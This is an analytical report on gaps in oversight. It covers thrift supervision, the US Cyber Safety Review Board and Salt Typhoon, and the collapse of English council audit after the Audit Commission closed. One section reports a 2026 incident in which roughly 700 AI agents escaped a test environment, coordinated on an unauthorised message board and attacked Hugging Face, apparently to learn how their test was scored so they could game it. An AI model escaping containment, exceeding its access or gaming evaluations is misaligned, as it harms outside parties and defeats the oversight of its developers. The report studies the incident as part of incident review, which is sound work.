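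Some broader evidence suggests that public and private enforcement are complements. After changes gave the SEC greater access to audit records and witness testimony, investors filed more class actions, according to a working paper by Khurana, Kyung and Li described in The Regulatory Review. The researchers interpret the increase as more private monitoring. If private enforcement were simply a substitute for public enforcement, one would expect fewer class actions.

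This is still indirect evidence about withdrawal, because the researchers studied an increase in public oversight, and reversing a change does not always reverse its effects. For example, company managers gave more guidance when they lost analysts but did not give less when they gained analysts. If a regulator withdrew, investors' lawyers might likewise develop other sources, such as former employees or journalists.

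Private suits are more likely to survive without a public investigator when the victims already know the facts. A worker who has not been paid, for example, does not need an agency to discover it. Many laws allow private suits, and The Regulatory Review cites a study that found more than 3,500 provisions for private enforcement in the laws of the fifty states. But such suits are less likely to survive when the hazard is concealed, and many safety functions exist because the people at risk cannot see the danger.

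### From finance to aircraft and AI

The thrift result probably carries over to any industry in which a firm gains from taking a risk and others bear most of the loss. Deposit insurance put the thrifts in that position, and a factory that saves money by neglecting a valve is in a similar one, because it puts its neighbours at risk. An aircraft manufacturer has some reason to be careful even without a regulator, because airlines may stop buying its planes after an accident. The thrifts' new lending powers probably made matters worse, so a two-year gap in supervision may do more damage in an industry that is changing quickly, as AI is, than in one whose main hazards are well known.

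Private actors will probably do less to replace a lost monitor outside finance. In finance, shareholders and managers can see the cost of the loss in the share price, and Balakrishnan and colleagues found almost no response where the loss had little effect on trading. No market prices a missing safety inspection. A chemical company may learn the inspection's value only after an explosion, which may harm neighbors who own none of its shares.

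Most companies in the analyst studies also still had other analysts after losing one. The average company in the study by Balakrishnan and colleagues had about seven before the closures. If losing one of seven made forecasts less accurate, losing a country's only accident investigator could do much more harm, although it might also attract more attention. The thrifts are a closer comparison, because they lost nearly all their supervisors at once.

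The results also apply to some safety functions better than others. Supervisors and analysts affect how firms behave by watching them, as auditors and inspectors do. Incident review works mainly by explaining what went wrong. If nobody investigated crashes, airlines might keep making mistakes that an investigation would have explained, even if they took no more risks. A study of a lapse in incident review would therefore need to look for repeated accidents with the same cause, as well as reckless behaviour of the kind Kandrac and Schlusche measured.

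A similar study of AI testing would also be harder. Thrifts reported their loans on standard forms, so economists could reconstruct what happened more than thirty years later. Developers of AI models publish much less consistent information about hazards.

Some gaps in monitoring are harder to repair than others. Officials could eventually close a failed thrift and sell what was left, but if a developer releases an AI model for anyone to download during a gap in testing, a tester who later finds a serious hazard cannot get the copies back.

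## Judging incident review: the US Cyber Safety Review Board and the AI incidents of 2026

The Cyber Safety Review Board is a convenient first case for the seven-step check because it performed one function, finished only three reviews and lost all its members on the same day.

### The board in a normal year

President Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021, after hackers used software from SolarWinds to enter government and corporate networks. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in February 2022. Trey Herr, who led cybersecurity research at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told a Senate committee in 2024 that the board had members from seven federal bodies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, and seven from companies such as Google and Verizon (Herr 2024, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*). According to MeriTalk, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure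 Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, managed and funded the board.

The president or the homeland security secretary could ask for a review, and the most serious incidents triggered one automatically. Board members questioned the companies and agencies involved, then sent a report through CISA's director to the secretary. DHS published what it could. The board could not make anyone talk to it, and nobody had to follow its recommendations.

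The Board's first review covered Log4j, free software that a huge number of systems relied on and that had a serious flaw. The second covered Lapsus$, a criminal group that got into large companies using fairly simple tricks, and the third covered a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. The Board produced three reviews in just under three years, a baseline of about one a year. The Microsoft review took roughly seven months, from August 2023 to March 2024, which gives some idea of how long a successor would need.

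### What the Microsoft review found and changed

In the summer of 2023, a hacking group linked to China broke into the mailboxes of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It had access to some of them for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, as Brookings recounts. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of security failures at Microsoft. Some of these failures had not been public before, according to Greene, who advised the board's chair during the review.

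Microsoft's president accepted responsibility for every issue in the report and said the company was acting on every recommendation that applied to it. Its chief executive told all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. This was a remarkable response to an advisory board with no legal power over the company. But it is evidence only of what Microsoft promised and ordered, not of whether its customers are now harder to spy on.

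The effects of the other two reviews are more mixed. The head of the Federal Communications Commission credited the board when the commission acted against SIM-swapping, a fraud in which a criminal takes over someone's phone number. After the Log4j report, government and industry gave more support to the security of free software, but Herr thinks the Log4j and SolarWinds incidents themselves may have been the main reason.

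Greene considers the Microsoft review exactly the kind of work the board should do, because only the board could question the main people involved. He is less impressed by the choice to review Lapsus$, because industry already knew the group well, many people had published work on it, and the government had no special information to add. He does think that review's recommendations were good.

Of the six components, both reviews had expertise and publication, but only the Microsoft review had access that others lacked. Closing the board before the Lapsus$ review would have done little harm, but closing it before the Microsoft review might have kept the company's errors secret. The number of reviews stopped is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself. Greene led the team that drafted the order creating the board, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but that makes his criticism of the Lapsus$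 review more convincing.

### Weaknesses a successor need not copy

The board never reviewed SolarWinds, although that incident had prompted its creation and the president's order explicitly asked for a review. Herr offers two speculative reasons. One is that a review might have embarrassed the government, which would be a failure of independence. The other is that the board might have been unable to get useful evidence without a subpoena, which would be a failure of access.

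Critics also complained that the board did not explain how it chose its cases. In DHS's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023), the homeland security secretary cited the sensitivity of the subject in exempting the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires government advisory committees to meet in public. Members from technology companies had connections to many of the firms the board might examine, and often had to withdraw from reviews.

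The board's closeness to CISA also made companies wary of being frank with the agency, which needs their candor when it helps them respond to intrusions. During the Salt Typhoon intrusions, companies worried that CISA would pass what they told it to the board. Greene, then a senior CISA official, spent considerable time assuring them that it would not. He was astonished that they were more comfortable sharing embarrassing information with criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than with CISA.

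So the board may have been weakening one safety function, incident response, while it performed another. Removing it could have made CISA's job slightly easier. Greene would move the board's staff out of CISA and wait until an incident is over before starting a review. He does not think the problem is a reason to do without a board.

A fair check should compare any successor with the board as it actually operated, with voluntary access, uneven coverage and no authority. By that standard, fully replacing the board would be easier than its resemblance to an air accident investigator suggests.

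### Who has investigated Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, broke into American telecommunications companies, including Verizon and AT&T. It obtained a nearly complete list of the phone numbers that the Justice Department was wiretapping, which could have let China work out which of its spies the Americans had identified. The board was due to start reviewing the break-ins in December 2024. If this had taken as long as the Microsoft review, it would have ended around July 2025.

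The board's members lost their posts on 20 January 2025. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reports that the memo removing them covered every DHS advisory committee, with the stated aim of stopping the misuse of resources. In February, a senior DHS official told senators that the department would reinstate the board "at the right time". Four Democratic senators asked the department to do so in May. When Greene wrote in September 2025, the founding order was still in force but the administration had not appointed anyone.

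Other people have investigated parts of what happened:

- The Defense Department found that the group had also broken into state National Guard networks and stayed there for almost a year.
- The FBI issued an advisory that put the group's targets in more than 80 countries, as ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* reports.
- In August 2026, a bipartisan House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data centre space and network links in the US despite federal efforts to remove them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, adds that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers.

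None of these replaces the board's halted review. The National Guard finding concerns a different set of victims, the FBI's count shows the campaign's extent, and the House investigators were looking at Chinese carriers. The board would presumably have asked how the intruders got into the American companies, what those companies missed, and what all of them should change.

The FBI and the Defense Department have at least as much expertise as the board had, and better access to some of the evidence. But they were already responsible for investigating such attacks, and both had seats on the board. There is no sign that either did more because the board was gone. Herr adds that law enforcement investigations are designed to prove a case, not to give a full account of an incident or produce policy recommendations.

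In September 2026, two senators introduced a bill under which government and industry would write voluntary security practices for telecoms companies. Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, notes that the bill came nearly two years after the hack. Recommendations normally follow from a review, but whoever writes these practices will have to work from partial investigations and whatever the companies choose to tell them.

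The Salt Typhoon review as a whole should be recorded as "no successor found, autumn 2026". The old board would have had time to finish it more than a year before then, so it is no longer too early to check. "Lapsed" would be too strong because an agency may have completed a review in secret. A secret review might help the government protect its own networks, but it would not have the public effect that the Microsoft report had.

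### Who investigated the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, the AI company OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by escaping from test environments. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* mentions incidents involving Anthropic's models and a later one in which OpenAI's agents accessed a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency. It also notes that AI companies largely investigate and report such breaches themselves.

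The Hugging Face intrusion received more outside attention than that. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July. OpenAI's 37-page *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, names the security company CrowdStrike among the advisers OpenAI engaged to validate key findings. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested. Both reports appeared about six weeks after the intrusion ended, while the board's review of Microsoft took seven months.

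METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of the investigation. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They took no fee, but they used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models to analyse the data. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and how they reasoned. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and could remove any non-public information from the published text, except for a general description of the scope and terms.

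Shortly before, METR had set out what outsiders would need for a thorough investigation of this kind, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. It got some of it:

| What METR wanted | What it had at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Ability to run every model involved | One of the two, which accounted for about 5% of the agents |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 records, covering a little over 90% of activity on the agents' main message board |
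| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

OpenAI said it had deactivated the main model, even for its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution after such an incident, but it prevented anyone from checking how the model would behave in similar circumstances.

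### What the outsiders could and could not establish

METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that people had previously believed only one or two agents were responsible.

METR and Redwood also corrected the common explanation of the agents' motive. They concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers to their test and mostly wanted to learn how it was scored, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. Early accounts had said the agents wanted to steal the answers, which would suggest keeping the answers in a safer place, but that would not have removed the motive.

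These findings depended on OpenAI agreeing to share more records than it did at first. On the first visit, the investigators had about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the sample's limits, OpenAI invited them back and eventually gave them a much larger set, selected by searching for agents that had used the message board. METR reports that it expanded and revised its findings substantially after each of the two later visits. If OpenAI had refused, the investigators could have published their complaint but had no way to obtain the records.

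Many of the records contained millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. An accident board would be unlikely to let one of the pilots summarise the cockpit recordings, but nobody could have read these records in six days without AI help.

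The most important gap was in the scope, because METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's plans to prevent another. OpenAI had paused some of its tests early in July after a security problem and approved their restart on 7 July, the day before the agents set up their main message board. An accident investigator would want to know who approved the restart, on what evidence, and why OpenAI took until 20 July to discover that its own agents were responsible.

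The public depends mainly on OpenAI for answers to these questions. In its report, OpenAI admits that its monitoring was inadequate and that some early signals could have led to a quicker response (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But the report leaves out the exact instructions that OpenAI gave the agents, which METR and Redwood describe only in general terms. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

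Applying the component test to all three cases gives the following picture:

| Component | The board on Microsoft | Salt Typhoon since January 2025 | METR and Redwood on Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Voluntary, with good cooperation | Good for each agency within its remit | Voluntary, and limited to what OpenAI supplied |
| Expertise | Strong | Strong | Strong, but with heavy reliance on AI analysis |
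| Independence | Fair, with some members withdrawing | Varies by investigator | No fee, but OpenAI helped set the questions |
| Coverage | Causes, company culture and response | Separate parts of the campaign | Agents' behaviour, mostly over one week |
| Publication | Detailed public report | Advisories and a congressional report | Detailed public report, with redactions |
| Authority | None, but Microsoft promised to comply | No joint recommendations to the carriers | None, and remedies were out of scope |

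The outside investigation of Hugging Face performed part of the incident review function and corrected the public account within weeks. But it does not count as re-supply of the board's work, because OpenAI called in METR and Redwood in response to the incident, and nothing suggests that it would have acted differently if the board had still had members. The board also might not have taken the case, since it completed only one review a year.

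### Whether private investigators can do the job

Herr argued in 2024 that no private body was well placed or motivated to do the board's work properly. Companies that are attacked worry about their reputations and lawsuits. Incident response firms have to keep past and future clients happy, and their job is to restore systems rather than study the causes. His argument fits OpenAI's report well enough, since the company had an obvious interest in how it described its own failures.

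Herr's argument fits METR and Redwood less well, because they are neither victims nor contractors who depend on fees from the companies they examine. Their report shows that he was too sweeping about who might want to do such work. He was closer to the truth about the position investigators are in, since METR needs developers to keep inviting it in. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders again, and they write that this influenced judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but an investigator with a legal right to the evidence would not have had to consider whether companies would invite it back.

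The Cyber Safety Review Board had no such right either. Microsoft could have refused to cooperate, and the board could generally publish a company's non-public information only with permission. The two arrangements therefore differ less on access and publication than their official and unofficial status might suggest. They differ mainly in the questions the reviewers could consider. The board was free to criticise Microsoft's security culture, while METR and Redwood had agreed beforehand not to examine OpenAI's safeguards.

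A private arrangement could narrow that difference if a developer agreed to broader terms before anything went wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends narrowly defined redaction rights and giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. When the paper appeared, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to host independent evaluators inside their companies. Letting those evaluators investigate management's own decisions after a serious incident would be a harder test of their commitment.

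### Two bills for a new board

Members of Congress have proposed two official successors. In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, an independent five-member body. According to ExecutiveGov, the board could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings. It would also run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses, which the old board lacked. In November 2026, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. According to Infosecurity Magazine, that board would have no regulatory or enforcement power and would not assign legal liability.

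The lack of enforcement power is not a serious objection. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American air accident investigator on which the Cyber Safety Review Board was loosely modelled, cannot regulate anyone either, but it can demand evidence and it tracks whether people follow its recommendations. Subpoena power would have let an investigator of the Hugging Face incident examine the decision to restart the tests even if OpenAI did not agree, but it would not have made millions of pages of agent records easier to read.

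Each bill addresses different complaints about the old board. The ROOT CAUSE Act would set criteria for choosing incidents and rules on conflicts of interest, but it would also place the board within CISA, which Greene calls perhaps the biggest mistake in the original design. Markey's bill would keep the board out of CISA and give it the power to compel evidence. Greene also wants the board to have that power, but with tighter limits.

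For now, both bills belong under "announced, nothing supplied". Neither has led to an incident investigation, and the introduction of a bill is weak evidence that it will pass. DHS proposed in 2023 that Congress establish the Cyber Safety Review Board in law, but the board still depended on an executive order in January 2025, when a memo was enough to remove its members.

Even a statute might not have protected them. The president would appoint the five members of Markey's board, with the Senate's approval. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had a statute and Senate-approved members, but it lost its quorum in the same month.

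## Judging external audit: English local government after the Audit Commission

The US government dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board's members in a day and named nobody to take over their work. The UK government took more than four years to close the Audit Commission, the body in charge of auditing English councils, and Parliament passed a law on what would replace it. Private firms were auditing every council well before the Commission closed in 2015. Even so, only 1 percent of councils and similar bodies published audited accounts on time for 2022/23, and auditors never finished many of the late audits.

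### One body with several jobs

Outside auditors have inspected the accounts of English public bodies since 1844. In 1983, the new Audit Commission absorbed these "district auditors" and took charge of local audit in England and Wales (Murphy and Lakoma, 2025, *What is happening to Local Public audit in England?*). It chose each council's auditor, so a council could not pick a lenient one or drop a strict one. The Commission gave about 70 percent of the work to its own staff and the rest to accountancy firms.

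The Commission's remit later grew to include police, fire and health bodies. The Commission also inspected councils, compared their performance and published research on value for money. These jobs protect the public in different ways. An audit can catch errors and fraud in the accounts, while an inspection can show that a council with accurate accounts is running its services badly.

### The case for closing it

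*Administrative Paralysis*, by Brackley, Jose and colleagues, reports that the coalition government that took office in 2010 called the Commission "wasteful, ineffective and undemocratic". Ministers promised to scale back inspection and let councils choose their own auditors in an open market. They expected this to save £50 million a year, and in 2014 they raised the estimate to at least £1 billion over ten years.

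Critics had long accused the Commission of bureaucracy and heavy-handed inspections. It was also very powerful, since it appointed the auditors, employed most of them and judged the councils. This gave it a conflict of interest if the audits were poor. One academic study that Brackley and colleagues cite found that Parliament deliberately separated these functions.

Opponents warned that nobody would be in charge of the new system, that specialist expertise would disappear and that private firms would cost more in the long run. Some wanted to retain a smaller Commission to keep the functions together. Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, which audits central government, described the abolition as a policy decision and not a judgement on the Commission's merits.

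### Where each part went

| What the Commission did | Who did it after 2015 |
| --- | --- |
| Appointed auditors and set fees | Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company that the councils' association set up |
| Audited accounts | Private firms |
| Wrote the code auditors follow | National Audit Office |
| Checked the quality of audits | Financial Reporting Council, the regulator of company auditors, for major audits; professional institutes for others |
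| Led the system as a whole | Nobody at first |
| Inspected councils | No successor found |
| Compared councils and did research | National Audit Office, in part |

The open market never fully developed. Councils could appoint their own auditors, but about 99 percent of eligible bodies let PSAA do it for them. This preserved some independence, because those bodies did not choose who audited them.

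Inspection is a different case because ministers wanted much less of it. Auditors comment on whether each council has proper arrangements for getting value for money, which is a narrower task than inspecting its services or comparing it with its neighbours. The National Audit Office publishes national studies, including several on late audits. Murphy and Lakoma cite research that found less comprehensive assessments and less public oversight of councils' finances under the new system.

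Eric Pickles, the minister responsible for the abolition, also looked forward to members of the public holding councils to account as "armchair auditors", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Spending watchdog warns on backlog of audit opinions in local government*. Councils must open their draft accounts to public inspection for 30 working days, but a resident who objects to an item has to take it to the auditor, so public scrutiny still depends on professional auditors. In November 2026, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Overhauling the local audit system* (2026) proposed abolishing the 2015 transparency code, which tells councils what data to publish.

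The lack of a single body in charge turned out to be more serious. In 2020 Sir Tony Redmond, who reviewed local audit for the government, found that six bodies shared oversight of it: PSAA, the National Audit Office, the Financial Reporting Council, the ministry and two accountancy institutes. None had both the information and the power to deal with a system-wide problem.

The government proposed in 2021 that a new audit regulator should lead local audit, but kept postponing setting it up. The Financial Reporting Council prepared to fill in from 2022. Leadership returned to the ministry, MHCLG, in February 2025, according to PSAA's *Local audit leadership transferred to MHCLG* (2025).

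### From 97 percent to 1 percent

Murphy and Lakoma reproduce the share of bodies that met each year's deadline for publishing audited accounts. The last column adds some of the changes that might explain the fall.

| Accounts for | On time | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014/15 | 97% | The Commission closed in 2015 |
| 2015/16 | 97% | |
| 2016/17 | 95% | |
| 2017/18 | 87% | Deadline moved from 30 September to 31 July |
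| 2018/19 | 57% | Auditors' new appointments began |
| 2019/20 | 45% | Covid |
| 2020/21 | 9% | |
| 2021/22 | 12% | Deadline extended to 30 November |
| 2022/23 | 1% | |

The National Audit Office's *Progress update* (2023) gives the same percentages for 2015/16 and for 2019/20 to 2021/22, and the government's *Addressing the local audit backlog in England* confirms the 1 percent. The deadlines changed, so a difference of a few points between two years means little, but even with the extra time allowed for 2021/22, the share rose to only 12 percent.

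The number of outstanding audit opinions rose from 632 in November 2022 to a peak of 918 on 30 September 2023, according to CIPFA, the professional body for public finance accountants. Almost every local body missed the deadline for its 2022/23 accounts, which fell on the same day, so close to half of the 918 opinions had only just become overdue. The rest were from earlier years.

Brackley and colleagues found that auditors had completed 32 percent of English councils' audits for 2022/23 by June 2024. Some councils, particularly those at high financial risk, had gone as long as five years without audited accounts. Birmingham, Croydon and Slough, which had all run into severe financial trouble, were among the 68 bodies that still had accounts to publish when a statutory deadline passed that December. Late audits did not necessarily cause their problems, because a council in trouble often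 keeps poor records, which slow the audit down. None of the three had published all its draft accounts in time for the auditors to finish.

Late council audits also held up other organisations. The Ministry of Justice's 2021/22 accounts were months late, partly because it had to wait for assurance about local government pensions. NHS bodies use the same audit firms and reported growing concern about whether those firms had enough staff.

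### What the audits cost

Brackley and colleagues calculate that standard audit fees rose by 238 percent on average between 2022/23 and 2023/24. The National Audit Office reported that PSAA had told councils to expect an increase of 150 percent.

The two figures are compatible because they start from different bases. Suppose a council's standard fee was £100,000. A rise of 238 percent takes it to £338,000. Firms' hourly rates rose by about 151 percent in the same year, with an audit director's rate going from £165 to £414. At the old rates, £338,000 worth of work would have cost about £135,000. The extra £35,000 covers work that new rules had added or that firms had already been billing separately, which PSAA included in its starting figure. A council that was already paying for all of this work would have seen its bill rise by about 150 percent.

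Either figure is hard to reconcile with the promised savings, but neither shows that the abolition lost money overall. Fees had been lower for several years, and councils no longer had to prepare for the Commission's inspections. A full account would have to include these savings and the cost of repairing the system.

### Why the breakdown came late

A year after the Commission closed, 97 percent of bodies still met the deadline. Private firms had audited every council since 2012/13, and they performed well at first. Both facts are hard to explain if closing the Commission caused the collapse.

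The delay makes more sense if the withdrawal is dated from the end of the old arrangements rather than from the Commission's closure. The new system took full effect only in 2018/19, when firms began work under appointments made through PSAA or by councils themselves. That year, the share of accounts published on time fell from 87 to 57 percent, although the deadline was the same as the year before and Covid had not yet arrived.

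Redmond found in 2020 that fees for those appointments were at least 25 percent below what the work required. Price had counted for half the score when PSAA chose firms. The low fees were partly a result of the abolition, because the new system was designed to save money through competition. People often list them as a rival explanation, but they are one only to the extent that the Commission would have cut fees as deeply itself, which is possible given how short of money the government was.

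The other explanations fit the dates less neatly:

- Councils adopted more complex accounting standards in 2010/11. These require auditors to check the value of assets that have no obvious market, such as town halls. They made audits harder, but nearly all audits were still on time four years later, so the standards cannot have caused the collapse alone.
- Austerity also began years before the breakdown. It could have worn down councils' finance teams gradually, and the National Audit Office found shortages of experienced staff in both councils and audit firms.
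- Covid disrupted the 2019/20 audits, but by then more than two-fifths of bodies had already missed a deadline. The National Audit Office concluded that the pandemic made existing problems worse.
- The shorter timetable took effect with the 2017/18 accounts, when the share published on time first fell noticeably, and it probably contributed to the decline. It can't explain why performance got worse again when later deadlines gave auditors more time.
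- The Financial Reporting Council became stricter after corporate failures such as that of Carillion, a construction company that collapsed in 2018. The timing fits well. But this too is partly a result of the abolition, which had put the quality of major council audits in the hands of a regulator designed for companies.

Stricter oversight of quality also gave firms a reason to be late. Auditors risked trouble with the regulator if they signed inaccurate accounts, but very little if they delayed. Until 2023/24, firms could bill councils every quarter whether or not they had finished. After that, they received the whole fee once they had done 75 percent of the work. Brackley and colleagues argue that as audits became riskier, firms managed the risk by putting off signing them.

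Higher fees could not quickly fix the shortage of auditors. In its next round of contracts, PSAA based only 20 percent of the score on price, attracted three new firms and filled nearly all the posts it needed to. But two firms left, and the number of partners qualified to lead a local audit had risen only from 98 to 99 since 2021. Most of them were over 50. Local auditors, like the thrift supervisors who refused to move to Dallas, were hard to replace because few people outside the job had learned how to do it.

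### What Scotland and Wales add

Scotland and Wales each kept a single public body in charge of local audit. Wales is a particularly useful comparison because the Audit Commission once appointed auditors there too. Both nations also faced Covid, tight budgets and the new accounting standards.

Using data from the two national audit bodies, Brackley and colleagues found that by June 2024 auditors had completed 88 percent of council audits for 2022/23 in Scotland and 91 percent in Wales, compared with 32 percent in England. That means about four of Scotland's 32 councils and two of Wales's 22 had unfinished audits. For 2021/22, 59 percent of English audits were more than twelve months late, but no Scottish or Welsh audits were.

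This is strong evidence that pressures common to all three nations do not explain the collapse by themselves. It shows less clearly which feature of the English system was responsible, because Scotland and Wales had both a central body and public auditors, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. England's own history helps a little. Private firms met the deadlines under arrangements the Commission had left behind, which suggests that the loss of coordination and the terms of the new contracts mattered more than whether auditors worked for the state.

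The comparison also lacks Scottish and Welsh figures from before 2015, so it cannot show that the nations were previously on parallel trends. English councils may have faced deeper cuts or made more complicated investments, which could explain some of the difference. Keeping a public auditor does not prevent every delay. In July 2026, Audit Scotland reported significant delays at Clackmannanshire Council and said its leaders were making major decisions without fully understanding its finances, according to a news item in WiredGov's *LGA responds to NAO report on English devolution*.

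The evidence suggests that the way England replaced the Commission left local audit much less able to cope with pressures that Scotland and Wales largely withstood. It does not show that keeping the Commission unchanged would have avoided every delay.

### Clearing the backlog without doing the audits

In July 2024, a new government announced a series of "backstops", or final dates for publishing audited accounts. An auditor who had not finished by the backstop would normally issue a disclaimed opinion, a statement that they could not obtain enough evidence to give an opinion. In the announcement, which Parallel Parliament (2024) reproduces, the government predicted that auditors would issue hundreds of disclaimed opinions.

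| Accounts for | Backstop | Published by the backstop | Published by March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All years up to 2022/23 | 13 December 2024 | 84% | 99% |
| 2023/24 | 28 February 2025 | 87% | 97% |
| 2024/25 | 27 February 2026 | 91% | 93% |

The backlog disappeared largely because auditors stopped trying to complete the old audits. More than 200 authorities received at least one disclaimed opinion, according to Grant Thornton's *After the backstop*. EY's *From reset to recovery* says the backlog was cleared by design "at the cost of assurance". Grant Thornton and EY are two of the largest firms in this market, so they have an interest in how people explain its failure. But PSAA, which hired them, reached a similar view. Its *Audit Quality Monitoring Report* calls the widespread disclaimers a painful reminder of the system's failure.

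A disclaimed audit can have all six components of the function on paper, even though nobody has established whether the accounts are right. The auditor is qualified and independent, has a legal right to information, covers the whole council, publishes an opinion and can make formal recommendations. Re-supply in name only is usually difficult to prove because a successor seldom admits that it offers no protection, but here the auditor says so in the opinion.

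That verdict applies only to opinions on the accounts in the years auditors disclaimed. Auditors still had to report on arrangements for value for money, and could warn the public about serious problems. The government's list of bodies that missed the 2023/24 backstop marks six, including Gloucester City Council and Warrington Borough Council, as having no appointed auditor, so there was no one to issue even a disclaimer. Their audit for that year had lapsed, at least when the backstop passed.

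The backstops may still have been the best choice available. Finishing a four-year-old audit would have kept scarce staff from working on current accounts, which are more useful to councillors and residents. But a disclaimer makes the following year's audit harder. Suppose a council's unaudited accounts show £30 million in reserves. The next year, an auditor confirms that the council spent £4 million more than it received. The council now has £26 million only if the £30 million was correct, so the auditor may have to disclaim again or do extra work on the old figure. This is why the government allowed several years for recovery.

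### How much assurance has returned

For 2024/25, 91 percent of bodies published their accounts by the backstop, almost eleven months after the end of the financial year. In the Commission's last years, the share was similar, at 97 percent, but the deadline was only six months after the end of the year.

The opinions were also much weaker. In March 2026, the minister for local government reported in *Outcomes of the 27 February 2026 local audit backstop* (McGovern, 2026) that about 45 percent were disclaimed and about 44 percent were unmodified, meaning that the auditor accepted the accounts without reservation. Another 9 percent had improved from a disclaimed to a qualified opinion, in which the auditor accepts the accounts apart from specified problems. These figures add up to about 98 percent, but only 91 percent of bodies had a published opinion, so they must be shares of the opinions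 published, not of all the bodies that owed one. On that reading, only about 40 percent of all bodies (44 percent of 91 percent) had an unmodified opinion by the backstop.

Publication has continued to improve since then. By 31 July 2026, auditors had delivered 440 of the 457 opinions due for 2024/25 under PSAA's scheme, according to PSAA's *August 2026 update* (2026). That total includes disclaimers, so it is weak evidence of assurance. In June 2026, the head of the National Audit Office disclaimed his opinion on the UK public sector's combined accounts for the third year running, because of the lack of assurance over English councils.

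The government had hoped that most of the disclaimers would end with the 2024/25 accounts, but in December 2025 McGovern (2025) told Parliament that many bodies would also receive them for 2025/26 and 2026/27. The government now aims to clear them by the end of 2027/28. Even if it succeeds, some councils will have gone most of a decade without full assurance. Until the disclaimers are cleared, councillors can't be confident in the figures they use to set priorities and question officials, as ICAEW's *Government paves way for much needed Local Audit Office* points out.

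### A new central body

McGovern also said that a new Local Audit Office would open in autumn 2026. Eichler (2026), in *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts*, reported that it launched on 1 December, so it opened roughly on time. It will take on its duties in stages until April 2027.

The office will appoint auditors, oversee the quality of their work and coordinate the system, according to the government's guidance *Local audit reform*. These roles fill the gap in leadership that the Commission's abolition left. Ministers can also ask the office to examine bodies whose accounts are repeatedly late or inadequate. These examinations are much narrower than the Commission's inspections, which looked at services as well as accounts.

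The office may eventually employ auditors, too. Murphy and Lakoma report that the government wants public auditors to have 20 to 25 percent of the market at first, far below the Commission's 70 percent. The office would then have some auditors of its own if private firms leave, but less of the concentrated power that critics disliked in the Commission.

It is too early to say that the office has fully restored this function, because it has not yet overseen a complete audit cycle. The 2025/26 accounts will be a poor test because they are due by 31 January 2027, before the office has all its powers. A better test will be whether the share of clean opinions rises in the years after April 2027, since the share of opinions published on time could rise through disclaimers alone.

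### When audit becomes optional

English councils had to be audited throughout, even when nobody was available to do it properly. By contrast, the UK exempted many small private companies from compulsory audit, though some chose to keep buying one.

Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits*, studied what happened to these companies' credit ratings. Companies that kept their audits tended to receive upgrades, even though their accounts were no more reliable than before, while companies that dropped their audits tended to receive downgrades. Lennox and Pittman concluded that choosing an audit sent a good signal about a company, which it could not do when audits were mandatory.

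Audit survived in part without a legal requirement because some companies gained enough from it to pay for it. A council has much less to gain, since it can usually borrow from central government and its residents cannot take their council tax elsewhere if they distrust the accounts. If audit became optional for councils, those with the most to hide would probably be among the first to give it up.

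Lenders could learn something from a company's decision to drop its audit because other companies had kept theirs. A disclaimer on a council's accounts used to be a similar warning because auditors rarely issued one. After December 2024, a disclaimer could mean that the council's accounts were in disorder or only that its auditor had run out of time, and residents could not easily tell which.

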